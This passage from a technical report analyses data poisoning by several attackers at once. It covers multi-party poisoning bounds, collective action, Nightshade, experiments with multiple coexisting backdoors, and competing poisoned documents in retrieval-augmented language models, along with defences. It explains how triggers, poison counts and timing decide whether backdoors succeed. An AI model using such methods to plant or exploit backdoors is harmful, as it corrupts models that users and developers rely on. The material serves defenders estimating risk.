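Suppose $\mu = 0.05$ and the attacker fully controls 5 of 20 parties. The exponent is $1 - 5/20 = 0.75$, and $0.05^{0.75}$ is about 0.106, so the risk roughly doubles. Mahloujifar and colleagues give an example in which control of half the parties raises the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

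The attacker chooses examples by trial and error. When it is a controlled party's turn to send an example, the attacker draws an ordinary one from that party's data source and simulates the rest of the training as if every party were honest from then on. The attacker repeats this until the simulated model has the bad property, then submits the example that produced it.

The formula follows from first supposing that the attacker controls every example. He could then leave only the training histories that end badly, making each $1/\mu$ times as likely as before. This factor is the product of one ratio per accepted example: the probability of the bad outcome after that step divided by the probability before it. An attacker who controls only some of the steps gets only the ratios from those steps. If he picks his $k$ parties at random, he controls any given step with probability $q = pk/m$, so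 the geometric mean of his total factor is $(1/\mu)^q$. The ordinary average is never below the geometric mean, so the average probability of the bad outcome is at least $\mu \times (1/\mu)^q = \mu^{1-q}$. At least one set of $k$ parties must give a probability at least as high as the average, and the attacker corrupts that set.

The last step matters to a defender because the theorem applies to the best set of $k$ parties, not to any $k$ that happen to be hostile. The theorem also assumes that a single attacker directs all $k$ parties, which fits Sybil accounts and closely cooperating attackers but not attackers who share an aim without communicating.

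The attacker must also be able to draw samples from every party's data source, see the effect of what the others have submitted so far, and simulate the remaining training. With $\mu = 0.05$, he would need about 20 simulated runs on average to choose his first example, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend giving the attacker this much knowledge by analogy with cryptography, where security is defined against an attacker who has everything that might leak.

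The theorem gives very different results for the two datasets in the invented inventory. If five of the 200 accounts are hostile and each alters a fifth of its data, $pk/m = 0.005$ and a 5% risk rises only to about 5.08%. One hostile vendor out of two could raise the same risk to $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 22%.

The figure of 5.08% shouldn't reassure anyone about backdoors, because the theorem gives a minimum that some attack can always achieve. If an honestly trained model has a one-in-a-million chance of responding to a secret trigger as the attacker wants, the formula raises that chance to 1.07 in a million at $pk/m = 0.005$. Yet Souly and colleagues pushed attack success above 80% with at most 90 poisoned examples among 100,000. The theorem's attacker submits only correctly labeled examples that an honest party might have sent, whereas someone planting a backdoor invents examples that would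 otherwise never occur. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for a particular learner can do much better.

The theorem shows that no training method can completely cancel the influence of hostile parties if honest training already carries some risk of the bad outcome. A developer can still lower that risk or reduce the share of the data that any group of parties controls.

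### How large a group has to be

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups of users, such as workers on a gig platform, who agree to change their own data so that the platform's model treats them as they wish. Researchers in this field usually regard such action as legitimate. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, object that words like "attacker" and "defender" imply that the system is worth defending. The mathematics is the same whether or not the action is legitimate. "Planting a signal" means teaching the model to give a chosen label whenever the input carries a certain feature, which is how a backdoor works.

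The theory relates the group's success to four quantities:

- $\alpha$ is the group's share of the training data.
- $\xi$ is the share of clean data that already carries the signal, so a rare signal has a small $\xi$.
- $\Delta$ measures how strongly the clean data links the signal to some other label. It is at most 1, when clean examples with the signal never have the group's label.
- $\varepsilon$ is how far the model may depart from the best possible prediction for inputs with the signal.

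Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the theory to several groups. For a group acting alone, their result reduces to

$$S \;\geq\; 1 - \xi \cdot \frac{\Delta + 2\varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon} \cdot \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

where $S$ is the share of inputs carrying the signal that receive the group's label, which is nearly the same thing as the attack success rate.

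The bound relies on a model close to the best possible predicting the majority label among training examples with the signal, where the group's examples have its label and the clean ones have other labels. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the bound becomes $S \geq 1 - \Delta \cdot c/n$, where $n$ is the number of poisoned examples and $c$ is the number of clean examples that carry the signal.

The next table applies this to the five hostile accounts, with $\Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. In the right-hand column, the five groups have five triggers that never overlap.

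| Clean examples that carry the trigger | Guaranteed success with one shared trigger | Guaranteed success for each of five triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | None |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.0% | About 90% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, about 100 clean examples contain the trigger. The pooled 500 outnumber them five to one, while a separate group of 100 is about equal in number. With a less accurate model ($\varepsilon = 0.05$), the guarantee falls from 80.1% to about 76%.

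The count version also helps explain when an attacker needs a fixed share of the data and when a fixed number of examples is enough. A trigger made of ordinary words, such as a product's name, occurs in clean text at a roughly constant rate. Doubling the dataset therefore doubles $c$, and the attackers need twice as many examples to keep the same guarantee. An invented phrase has $c = 0$ however large the dataset grows, so adding clean data adds no examples that counteract the poisoned ones.

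But the last row of the table also shows a weakness in the theory. For a trigger that never occurs in clean data, the bound predicts complete success from a single poisoned example, yet attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The theory assumes that the model is nearly optimal on inputs with the trigger, however rare they are. A real model can be excellent on average and still have learned nothing about a phrase that appeared only a few times in its training data. An estimate of the harm therefore needs both the threshold from experiments, to judge whether there is enough poison for the model to learn the association, and the bound, to judge whether that poison outweighs the clean examples that contradict it.

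Hardt and colleagues concluded from their theory and experiments that groups of "exceedingly small fractional size" can exert significant control over a platform's model. This agrees with the work on poison counts for rare signals, but it would be a mistake to apply it to common ones. The first row of the table shows no guarantee for a group with 0.5% of the data when the signal is common.

The guarantee also weakens when the group can change inputs but not labels. The theory then assumes that every input has some minimum chance $p_c$ of carrying the group's label in clean data. With 500 examples, a trigger found in 1 in 10,000 clean examples and $p_c = 0.1$, the guarantee falls from 98% to about 84%. It would be lower still for carefully labelled photographs, where a picture of a cat has almost no chance of carrying the label "truck".

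All of these formulas assume an infinitely large dataset. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) replaced them with bounds for finite datasets, which a group can calculate from its own data and limited knowledge of the other groups. They report that the bounds held for classifiers trained on synthetic data and on US Census data.

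The bound includes a large allowance for sampling error. For the 500 pooled examples, the allowance is about 0.19 even if there are only ten labels, the trigger never occurs in clean data, every poisoned input looks identical and the group accepts a 5% chance of being wrong. That is far larger than the group's share of the dataset, 0.005, so the bound guarantees nothing. At the same share, it guarantees some success only if the dataset has more than roughly 140 million examples. The attack may still work without a guarantee. The allowance shrinks as the dataset grows, which fits the conclusion about single groups in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action.

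### When several groups act at once

For group $c$ among several, the 2025 bound of Battiloro and colleagues is

$$S_c \geq 1 - \frac{a_c\,\xi_c\,(1-\bar\alpha) + b\,\xi\,r_c}{\alpha_c}$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the combined share of all the groups, and $r_c$ is the share held by rivals, the groups that want a different label. The plain $\xi$ is an upper limit on the fraction of any other group's data that carries group $c$'s signal. The factor $a_c$ is the fraction with $\Delta$ and $\varepsilon$ from the single-group bound, and $b = (1+2\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. When $\varepsilon = 0$, $a_c = \Delta_c$ and $b = 1$. The part with $r_c$ is a penalty for competition, which disappears if no other group's data carries the signal or if every other group wants the same label.

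A defender can easily misuse this formula. Suppose the five hostile accounts share both a trigger and a target label, and the trigger occurs in 1 in 1,000 clean examples. If the defender enters them as five allied groups with 0.1% of the data each, there is no competition penalty, but each group's guaranteed success is only 0.5%. If the defender enters them as one group with 0.5%, the guarantee is 80.1%. The results differ for the same data because the proof subtracts the rivals' examples but drops the allies' examples to keep the formula simple. The defender should therefore merge all attackers who share a trigger and a target before using the formula, even if they did not coordinate.

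It can be hard to tell which attackers share a trigger. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort résumés by occupation. Two groups of equal size each inserted a special character into their résumés and changed the labels to a class they preferred. When both groups wanted the same class but used different characters, neither noticeably reduced the other's success.

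Surprisingly, groups could affect each other's success even when they used different characters and wanted different classes. With one pair of characters, each group did slightly better alongside the other, at least when few people took part. With another pair, the groups harmed each other, and one needed nearly twice as many participants as the other to succeed. Karan and colleagues traced this to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model. It had turned both characters into the same token, so the two groups were unknowingly using the same trigger for different classes. Some groups' success rates fell from almost 100% alone to nearly 25% when another group acted at the same time.

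The same accident could help aligned attackers. Suppose two groups want the same output but choose different characters. If the tokenizer merges those characters, the groups' examples add up as if they had planned it. The defender should compare suspicious examples after tokenization, because their raw text would not show the connection.

Karan and colleagues also simulated groups that rated films to influence a recommender system. They used the MovieLens 100k dataset and groups of 10, 20 or 50 users, and ran each arrangement 100 times. Two groups that promoted different sets of films helped each other, and so did two groups that demoted different sets. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even when they were made up of users with very different tastes. A group's size mattered more than how alike its members were.

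These models were small, and the film experiment used an older technique that represents each user and film by a short list of numbers, so the effects may go in a different direction in a large language model. Still, the film groups strengthened one another without sharing a target, which counting examples per trigger would not have predicted.

### Nightshade: many artists with one tool

The clearest case of this kind is Nightshade, an attack on text-to-image models that researchers at the University of Chicago introduced in 2023. These models learn from pictures with captions. Nightshade makes small changes to a picture of, say, a dog, so that people still see a dog but the model's internal representation resembles that of a cat. The caption still correctly describes a dog. A model that trains on enough such pairs starts to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. Because the trigger is the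 ordinary word "dog", the attack affects every user who types it.

*Nightshade* (2023) presents its tool for altering pictures as a possible way to encourage model developers and content owners to negotiate licences. The artists who use the tool are aligned attackers, and they don't have to agree on which pictures to alter or when to publish them.

The attack is practical because the poison competes only with the clean images of one concept. A training set may hold hundreds of millions of images, but far fewer show any particular concept, and that smaller number is the $c$ of the collective-action bound. In the experiments, fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator from 2023. The damage also spread to related concepts, so poisoning "dog" may also affect "puppy", and artists who poison related concepts can strengthen each other's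 attacks.

The researchers then attacked many concepts in the same model. After about 250, the model could no longer produce meaningful images, even for prompts that nobody had targeted. Counting each concept separately would have predicted only 250 local faults. Poison with different triggers therefore had a combined effect that served the artists' shared aim of making the model less useful.

The researchers made all the poison themselves, so the experiment shows what many uncoordinated artists might achieve if enough of their pictures reached the training set. Real artists would spread their efforts unevenly. Popular subjects would attract more poisoned pictures, but they also have more clean pictures to dilute them. The tool can partly make up for the artists' lack of coordination. Two strangers who use it produce compatible poison if it steers every picture of a dog towards the same wrong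 concept. If each user steers dogs towards a different concept, their pictures may partly cancel out, making the model less likely to draw any one of those concepts, though they could still damage its ability to draw dogs.

Since then, researchers have worked on removing such changes before training. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) examines how LightShed, a system that tries to detect and undo them, handles pictures treated with Nightshade, Glaze (a related tool that protects an artist's style), or both. LightShed suppresses the subject of a picture so that the added pattern stands out, estimates that pattern, and subtracts it from the picture. It also scores how likely each picture is to have been altered.

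This approach takes advantage of artists using the same tool. Thousands of artists who never coordinated still leave traces of the same algorithm, so one detector trained on those traces can screen for all of them. Artists who each invented their own method would be harder to screen for, though presumably few could invent one.

A developer may not need a specialised detector. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to a text instruction, can strip many kinds of protective changes when a user asks them to remove noise. They outperformed earlier attacks built for particular protections, and the pictures remained useful. The method may not work on every kind of protection, so a developer worried about Nightshade should test it on Nightshade images. Redrawing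 every picture in a very large dataset would also be expensive, and it might remove fine detail that the model should learn.

These results don't show whether artists have damaged any current commercial generator. The cleaning experiments measure what is left in a picture after cleaning, and the original attacks were on models from 2023 and earlier. Newer generators may train on different data and represent images differently, so the figure of 100 pictures may no longer apply. To estimate the risk for a particular model, its developer would need to know how many altered and clean pictures of each concept remain after filtering. The developer could then train two small copies of the model, one with the suspected pictures and one without, and compare their images of the affected concepts and of unrelated ones.

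## Estimating the harm from attackers with different aims

Attackers who want different things each need their own backdoor. If 20 unconnected people poison one dataset, the developer may end up with 20 working backdoors, a few or none, depending on how the backdoors affect one another during training. Results from experiments on image classifiers seem to conflict. Datta and colleagues found in 2021 that each attacker's success falls steeply as others join in, and concluded that a developer is better off with several attackers than with one. But when two other groups, Li and colleagues and Alex and colleagues, put up to ten backdoors into one model, most of them worked.

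An attacker can do worse in company for two reasons. If the attackers split a fixed amount of poison, each has less of it, which is dilution. The other attackers' examples may also make the model worse at learning his backdoor, even when his own poison count stays the same, which is interference. Suppose $m$ attackers share $T$ poisoned examples equally. Let $S_{\text{alone}}(n)$ be the success rate of a lone attacker with $n$ examples, and $S_{\text{group}}(n)$ his success rate with the same $n$ when the others are present. His total loss is then

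$$S_{\text{alone}}(T) - S_{\text{group}}(T/m) = \underbrace{S_{\text{alone}}(T) - S_{\text{alone}}(T/m)}_{\text{dilution}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{alone}}(T/m) - S_{\text{group}}(T/m)}_{\text{interference}}$$

Interference is negative if the other attackers help an attacker succeed. Independent attackers normally bring their own poisoned examples, so a new attacker doesn't reduce the number that anyone else has. Dilution is therefore mostly a product of how researchers set up their experiments, and only interference could protect a real developer.

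### When attackers seem to spoil one another's backdoors

Datta and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). The developer supplied 40% of the data pool, and the attackers supplied the other 60% in equal shares. Each attacker generated a random pattern of coloured pixels as a trigger, added it to 20% of their own pictures and gave those pictures the label they wanted. Poison therefore made up about 12% of the pool regardless of the number of attackers, and each attacker contributed less of it when there were more of them.

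| Attackers | Poison per attacker, as a share of the pool | Average attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Average attack success, MNIST | Clean accuracy, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| 2 | 6% | 45.4% | 89.4% | 45.0% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 22.3% | 88.6% | 15.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 12.7% | 79.2% | 8.6% | 72.2% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 9.3% | 74.5% | 5.1% | 68.1% |

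The paper calls this decline linear, but the success rate is closer to inversely proportional to the number of attackers. It halves with two attackers and drops to about a quarter or less with five. With ten, the backdoors have practically disappeared. A model that ignored the triggers would still put about 10% of the pictures in the target class if the test set included that class.

The attackers could also escalate by raising their "poison rate" setting. Five attackers on CIFAR-10 who all wanted the label "bird" had success rates between 3.3% and 18.3%. When one of them raised the setting from 0.2 to 0.4, that attacker's success rate rose to 53.3%, and none of the others exceeded 9.2%. On MNIST, the attacker who escalated reached 98.3%. When all five raised the setting to 0.9, none of them exceeded 8.3% on CIFAR-10, an outcome the paper compares to "mutually assured destruction".

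This setting controls the share of an attacker's pictures that carry the trigger, the size of the area the trigger occupies, and how densely it fills that area. The attacker who escalated therefore had a bigger trigger as well as more poison, and the experiment can't show which of these helped him. The result at 0.9 is also puzzling. At that setting, 54% of all the pictures in the pool carried a trigger and the label "bird", so one would expect the model to call triggered pictures birds.

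In a separate comparison, four attackers on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 48.5% when they all wanted the same label and 19.7% when each wanted a different one. But in the escalation experiment, four attackers who shared a label at the same setting had success rates between 11.6% and 14.1%. The two shared-label runs appear to be the same experiment, yet the gap between their results is larger than the effect of changing the labels.

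### When ten backdoors fit in one model

Li and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of poison, but got very different results. They used ten kinds of trigger from earlier research, from a single altered pixel to a slight warping of the whole picture, and in this experiment they put at most one trigger in each picture. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, and varied the amount of poison and how they changed the labels. The figures below are averages over the ten triggers and four networks.

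| Total poison in the training set | Poisoned pictures per trigger | Attack success, one label for all triggers | Attack success, next class in the list | Attack success, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 63.99% | 15.39% | 41.16% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

Clean accuracy stayed at 95% or 96% throughout. The "next class" scheme is probably the hardest to learn because the model has to recognise both the trigger and what is in the picture to move the label along by one. The paper's formula for the random scheme seems to give each picture its own random label. No model could predict such labels much better than chance, so Li and colleagues presumably chose one target at random for each trigger and kept it fixed.

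They also compared ten triggers with one. When they trained a separate ResNet-18 for each trigger, using the full 10% of poison each time, success averaged 97.96%. When all ten triggers shared the 10%, it averaged 97.95%. The total loss in the formula above was therefore almost zero, even though each backdoor had only a tenth of the poison. Both averages are close to the maximum, so the comparison couldn't reveal a small effect, and Li and colleagues did not repeat it with less poison. They attribute the much lower success at 0.2% to weak triggers, not to triggers overwriting one another. This is plausible with only ten pictures per trigger, but confirming it would require a run with one trigger and ten pictures.

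Attackers also differ widely at low rates, which the averages don't show. When each attacker had ten pictures and all shared a label, a trigger called Dynamic, which a program tailors to each picture, worked 90.28% of the time, while one called Smooth worked 1.81% of the time. A defender who planned for the 33% average would badly underestimate an attacker who chose Dynamic.

On larger pictures, the size of the trigger mattered more. In a 20-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, four of the five reported triggers succeeded 85% to 96% of the time when total poison was 10% and all triggers shared a label. At 1%, the three triggers that covered the whole picture still succeeded 53% to 65% of the time, while the two that covered a small area succeeded less than 8% of the time.

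### Attacks that keep their full strength

Alex and colleagues came closest to measuring interference directly, because each attack used the same number of poisoned pictures alone as it did alongside the others. They trained ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with seven attacks and on GTSRB with six. GTSRB is a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. Each attack had a different target class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest attack, Narcissus, used 25 poisoned pictures and the largest used 1,500. Narcissus uses a trigger that a program optimises in advance. Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB.

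| Attack | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, together | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch in a corner | 92.9% | 91.6% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Single pixel in a corner | 67.1% | 35.0% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Faint random noise | 99.99% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Faint dimple pattern | 99.9% | 96.7% | 99.96% | 100% |
| Stripes, with correct labels | 18.9% | 45.4% | 57.0% | 49.4% |
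| Narcissus | 75.6% | 99.9% | Not used | Not used |
| Change to the picture's frequencies | 99.97% | 99.98% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Average | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |

Clean accuracy barely changed. Most of the strong attacks remained strong, and the average interference on CIFAR-10 was slightly negative, meaning the attacks did a little better together. The larger rise on GTSRB comes entirely from the single pixel. Without it, the average there falls from 89.1% to 88.5%.

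On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack failed alone but worked more than 90% of the time alongside the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch, which occupied the same corner, made the network more sensitive to that part of the image. But the patch and the pixel also shared a corner on CIFAR-10, where the pixel's success rate fell by almost half when the attacks were combined. The experiments also differed in the pixel attack's share of the training set, which was 4% on GTSRB and only 1% on CIFAR-10. Training on all the GTSRB attacks except the patch would be a simple test of whether the patch explains the pixel's success.

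A defender estimating the harm therefore can't test each suspected attack alone and dismiss those that fail. A backdoor that fails alone may succeed because an unrelated attacker planted another one. The effect may not be limited to small images. In the conference version of their paper, Alex and colleagues report that attacks on a model trained on ImageNet-1k succeeded 88.57% of the time on average before they applied BaDLoss, their method for screening training examples.

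### Backdoors that arrive one after another

In all these experiments, the model trained on every attacker's poison at the same time. Li and colleagues also introduced their triggers one after another, on ResNet-18 only, switching to the next trigger every ten epochs (passes through the training data). The single-pixel backdoor worked 91.85% of the time just after the model learned it, 40.95% after the model had trained on a checkerboard patch, and 2.48% after the next trigger, a pattern from an attack called Trojan. Almost all the triggers became less effective in this way as the model trained on later ones.

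The paper does not make fully clear what the model trained on at each step. Its formulas keep the earlier poison in the dataset when an attacker adds a new trigger, and a model that keeps training on an association should not forget it so quickly. But the paper also compares the procedure to a developer downloading a poisoned model and fine-tuning it on other data, which would not normally contain the old poison. If the earlier poison was gone, the model's loss of the earlier associations looks like ordinary forgetting and has little to do with rivalry between attackers.

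Some backdoors weakened and then recovered. The checkerboard patch's success rate had dropped to 45%, but returned to 100% after the model trained on Dynamic. Li and colleagues think that the two triggers have similar pixel patterns, so learning Dynamic refreshed what the model retained of the patch. Triggers could also activate one another's backdoors. Trojan activated Dynamic's backdoor 93.66% of the time, and Dynamic activated Trojan's 79.18% of the time. These two triggers may be alike because programs optimised both.

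A defender should therefore still treat a backdoor as a threat after later training has weakened it, because an unrelated attacker may revive it without knowing that it exists.

### Why the results differ

The table lists the main differences in design. For the successive runs, the paper does not specify the labelling scheme and uses its default amount of poison.

| | Datta and colleagues | Li and colleagues, joint training | Li and colleagues, successive training | Alex and colleagues |
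|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | Total poison, about 12% of the pool | Total poison, between 0.2% and 10% | Poison for each trigger | Poison for each attack |
| Poison per backdoor | 12% for one attacker, 1.2% for each of ten | 0.02% to 1% | 1% | 0.05% to 3% on CIFAR-10 |
| Triggers | Random pixel patterns, all made in the same way | Ten different kinds | Different kinds | Six or seven different kinds |
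| Target labels | Shared in some runs, separate in others | Three schemes | Not specified | Separate |
| Training | Joint | Joint | One trigger after another | Joint |
| Outcome | Each attacker's success collapses | Nearly all backdoors work at 10%, few at 0.2% | Later triggers overwrite earlier ones, and some return | Most backdoors work, with large changes in a few |

Dilution can't be the main cause of the collapse, even though the design reduces each attacker's data as the number of attackers grows. With ten attackers, each attacker's poison still made up 1.2% of the pool, but the average success on CIFAR-10 was 12.7%. With two attackers at 6% each, it was only 45.4%. Li and colleagues got 97.95% on the same dataset and type of network, using ten triggers at 1% each.

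The kind of trigger may account for part of the gap. Datta's attackers all used random pixel patterns from the same generator, so the model may have learned to detect a trigger without distinguishing one attacker's from another's. If $m$ attackers each want a different label, such confusion would give each of them a success rate of about $1/m$, close to the figures in the first table. But the success rates of two attackers who both wanted "bird" also fell to between 45% and 50%, even though confusing their triggers should have done them no harm. Sparse random patterns may be hard to learn, in which case each attacker would need far more poison than someone who uses a conspicuous patch. A run with only one such trigger, at 1.2% of the pool, would show whether they are.

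A more worrying difference is in clean accuracy. It fell to 74.5% on CIFAR-10 and 68.1% on MNIST as the attackers multiplied, although the total amount of poison stayed the same. Even very simple programs recognise more than 90% of MNIST digits. Li and Alex saw almost no loss of clean accuracy when they combined attacks. Something in Datta's runs apparently damaged learning in general, and a model that has trouble learning digits may also have trouble learning triggers. (The damage is also a harm in its own right. A vandal who only wanted a worse model would be pleased with 68%.)

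Backdoors can coexist even when each has its own label, as they did when Alex and colleagues used a different label for every attack. It is less clear whether separate labels make each backdoor harder to learn. In Li's experiments on CIFAR-10, triggers with a common label worked better on average than those with random labels at every poisoning rate, and Datta's comparison with four attackers on the same dataset also suggests that a common label helps. The reason may be that the model can learn a crude rule, such as classifying any odd-looking image as a truck, so every attacker benefits from the others' examples. But on the ImageNet subset with 1% poison, random labels worked better on average, mostly because of the checkerboard patch, which worked 38.6% of the time with random labels and 7.8% with a common one.

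The effect of timing is clearer. One team found that the same kinds of trigger coexisted when a model was trained on them together, but overwrote one another when it was trained on them one after another.

None of the three papers adds attackers one at a time while keeping the poison per attacker, the type of trigger and the labelling scheme constant. That experiment would show how interference grows with the number of attackers. Alex and colleagues went straight from one attack to six or seven, so their results don't show whether the second attacker matters more than the seventh. Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to assume that independent backdoors coexist under joint training.

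### Two defences built on the number of attackers

Datta and colleagues proposed a defence, called agent augmentation, that uses the attackers' apparent rivalry. The developer simulates many extra attackers by adding random triggers to some of its own pictures while leaving the labels correct, so the model is trained on many strange patterns that predict nothing.

With a single attacker on CIFAR-10, the fake triggers reduced attack success from 92.5% to 7.4%, but clean accuracy also fell from 92.6% to 78.9%. With ten attackers, attack success fell from 12.7% to 5.2%, and clean accuracy from 79.2% to 76.2%. The single-attacker case is more informative because there were no rival attackers to weaken the attack, so the fake triggers must have caused the drop in attack success.

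The developer generated those fake triggers with the same procedure as the attackers. A model that has learned to ignore random pixels may still respond to a warped picture or a faint pattern of stripes, and a real developer wouldn't know which kind of trigger to imitate. Few developers would accept a loss of almost 14 points of clean accuracy.

Agent indexing requires the developer to know who contributed each example and who is using the model. The developer trains a separate model for every contributor, leaving out that contributor's data. When a contributor submits a picture, the system uses the model trained without their data. That model still contains the other attackers' backdoors, but the contributor doesn't know their triggers. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate to 4.5% with one attacker and 2.1% with ten. Clean accuracy was 87.6% and 85.3%, respectively, much higher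 than with the fake triggers.

For the invented fine-tuning set from the inventory, indexing would mean training 200 models. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when two attackers share a trigger and a label, because leaving out one attacker's data still leaves the other's. One person could cause this failure with two Sybil accounts. Indexing also protects only against attackers who use the backdoor themselves. A reseller who poisons a model to praise his product wants other people to receive the praise, and an ordinary customer's question would go to a model trained on the reseller's data.

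### What to assume in an estimate

Suppose ten of the 200 accounts in the invented inventory belong to independent attackers, and each fills its allowance of 500 examples with poison. If a backdoor needs 250 examples, each attacker has enough, and a defender who assumes the attacks don't interfere with one another should plan for ten backdoors. Datta's results would suggest planning for hardly any. The defender should plan for ten, because the two estimates are too far apart to average and the evidence that backdoors can coexist is stronger.

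The developer can improve on this with a few runs of a small model and harmless test triggers. For ten attackers, the first run has a single trigger with all 5,000 examples, the second has the same trigger with 500, and the third has ten triggers with 500 each. The difference between the first two runs is the dilution, and the difference between the second and third is the interference. Each run needs several random seeds, because Alex's single pixel shows that one backdoor can gain or lose a great deal while the average hardly changes.

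All the experiments so far used image classifiers. Language models learn from much longer examples and produce whole texts, so their backdoors may interfere in other ways. A developer of a language model should therefore run the test on a language model.

### Rivals who want the same answer

In the three image studies, each attacker used a different trigger, so all of them could succeed at once. Competing attackers, such as two vendors of accounting software, can't all fully succeed because they want different answers to the same question.

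The usual training penalty indicates who should win. For each example, the penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the example's answer. If $n_j$ examples give answer $j$ to the same question, the total penalty is

$$-\sum_j n_j \log p_j$$

and it is lowest when $p_j = n_j / \sum_i n_i$. In other words, the model should give each answer a probability equal to its share of the examples.

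Suppose one vendor plants 300 examples recommending its product, a rival plants 200 recommending its own, and 100 legitimate examples recommend a third. A system that fits these examples perfectly would give the three products probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. If it always gives the most probable answer, it will recommend only the first vendor's product, and the rival's 200 examples will have no effect. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it will recommend each vendor's product some of the time.

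If a defender removes only the larger vendor's examples, the rival's share rises to 67% and the model gives the rival's answer instead. An audit should therefore look for every planted answer to a question, including those the model doesn't currently give. These shares are only a first guess, because a real model also generalises from other questions and products, but they show why having modestly more poisoned examples than a rival can decide which answer the model gives.

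The most detailed experiment on competing attackers is in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models that look up documents before they answer. A retriever program searches a collection for text related to the question and passes what it finds to the model. The attackers add false documents to that collection rather than to the model's training data. The model's parameters never change, so deleting the documents ends the attack.

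In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 100 factual questions, using five retrieved documents for each. Chen and colleagues prepared several similarly plausible wrong answers to every question, and each attacker planted five documents to get the model to give a different one. A lone attacker could therefore fill all five places, while two attackers had ten planted documents competing for them.

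They compared seven published methods in repeated random contests. In each round, between two and seven methods attacked the same question, and the team rotated the wrong answers among them so that nobody benefited from an easier one. From the outcomes, they calculated a score $\theta$ for each method with the Bradley–Terry model, an old technique for ranking competitors, which sets the probability that method $i$ beats method $j$ at

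$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

After each round, winners' scores go up and losers' scores go down, with larger changes for surprising results.

| Method | Success alone | Success in company | Score $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG, with inside knowledge of the retriever | 84.2% | 12.3% | 0.11 |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 10.6% | −0.14 |
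| PoisonedRAG, without that knowledge | 73.8% | 7.6% | −0.23 |
| CorpusPoison | 41.4% | 6.2% | −0.35 |
| ContentPoison | 36.0% | 0.8% | −0.53 |
| GARAG | 7.0% | 0.6% | −0.56 |

The scores are more reliable as a ranking than as probabilities. They imply that GASLITE has about a 90% chance of beating GARAG, although its success rate alongside other attackers was roughly 100 times GARAG's. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues stopped once the ranking had held steady for several rounds, without waiting for the scores to settle.

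GASLITE and the better-informed version of PoisonedRAG were almost equally successful when each attacked alone, but when several attackers competed, one kept most of its success and the other lost most of it. AdvDecoding did better in competition than the less-informed version of PoisonedRAG, despite a much lower success rate alone. The main reason is that a document has to be retrieved before it can mislead the model. When the team bypassed the search and gave the model one document from each method, AdvDecoding's text was less persuasive than that of the less-informed PoisonedRAG (41.9% against 61.5%). AdvDecoding did better in competition because the retriever returned more of its documents.

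Training data has no such limit of five places, and one attacker's poison does not keep another's out of the dataset. A developer therefore can't use this ranking to predict which attacker would prevail in training. The experiment is more useful as a warning about testing, because in training too, an attack's success rate when it is the only attack may be a poor guide to its success against rivals.

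The middle of the ranking also depends on the conditions. When the attackers knew a question's meaning but not its exact wording, the better-informed version of PoisonedRAG had the highest success rate when attacking alone, at 87.4%, but this fell to 7.3% when it competed with other attackers. The less-informed version moved up to second place, behind GASLITE. GASLITE also remained first under each of three defences, though its success rate against competitors fell to between 42.5% and 48.1%.

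Timing could matter as much as the choice of method. ContentPoison succeeded in 10% of cases when its documents and CorpusPoison's were planted at the same time, and in none when its documents were planted first. When they were planted second and could be tailored to CorpusPoison's documents, it succeeded in 40% of cases, slightly more than when it was used alone. Chen and colleagues tested ContentPoison on only 20 questions because it needs so much computing time, so 10% is just two questions. Even so, an attacker who can see what rivals have already published has an advantage that tests of simultaneous attacks don't measure.

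## Testing a model poisoned at more than one training stage

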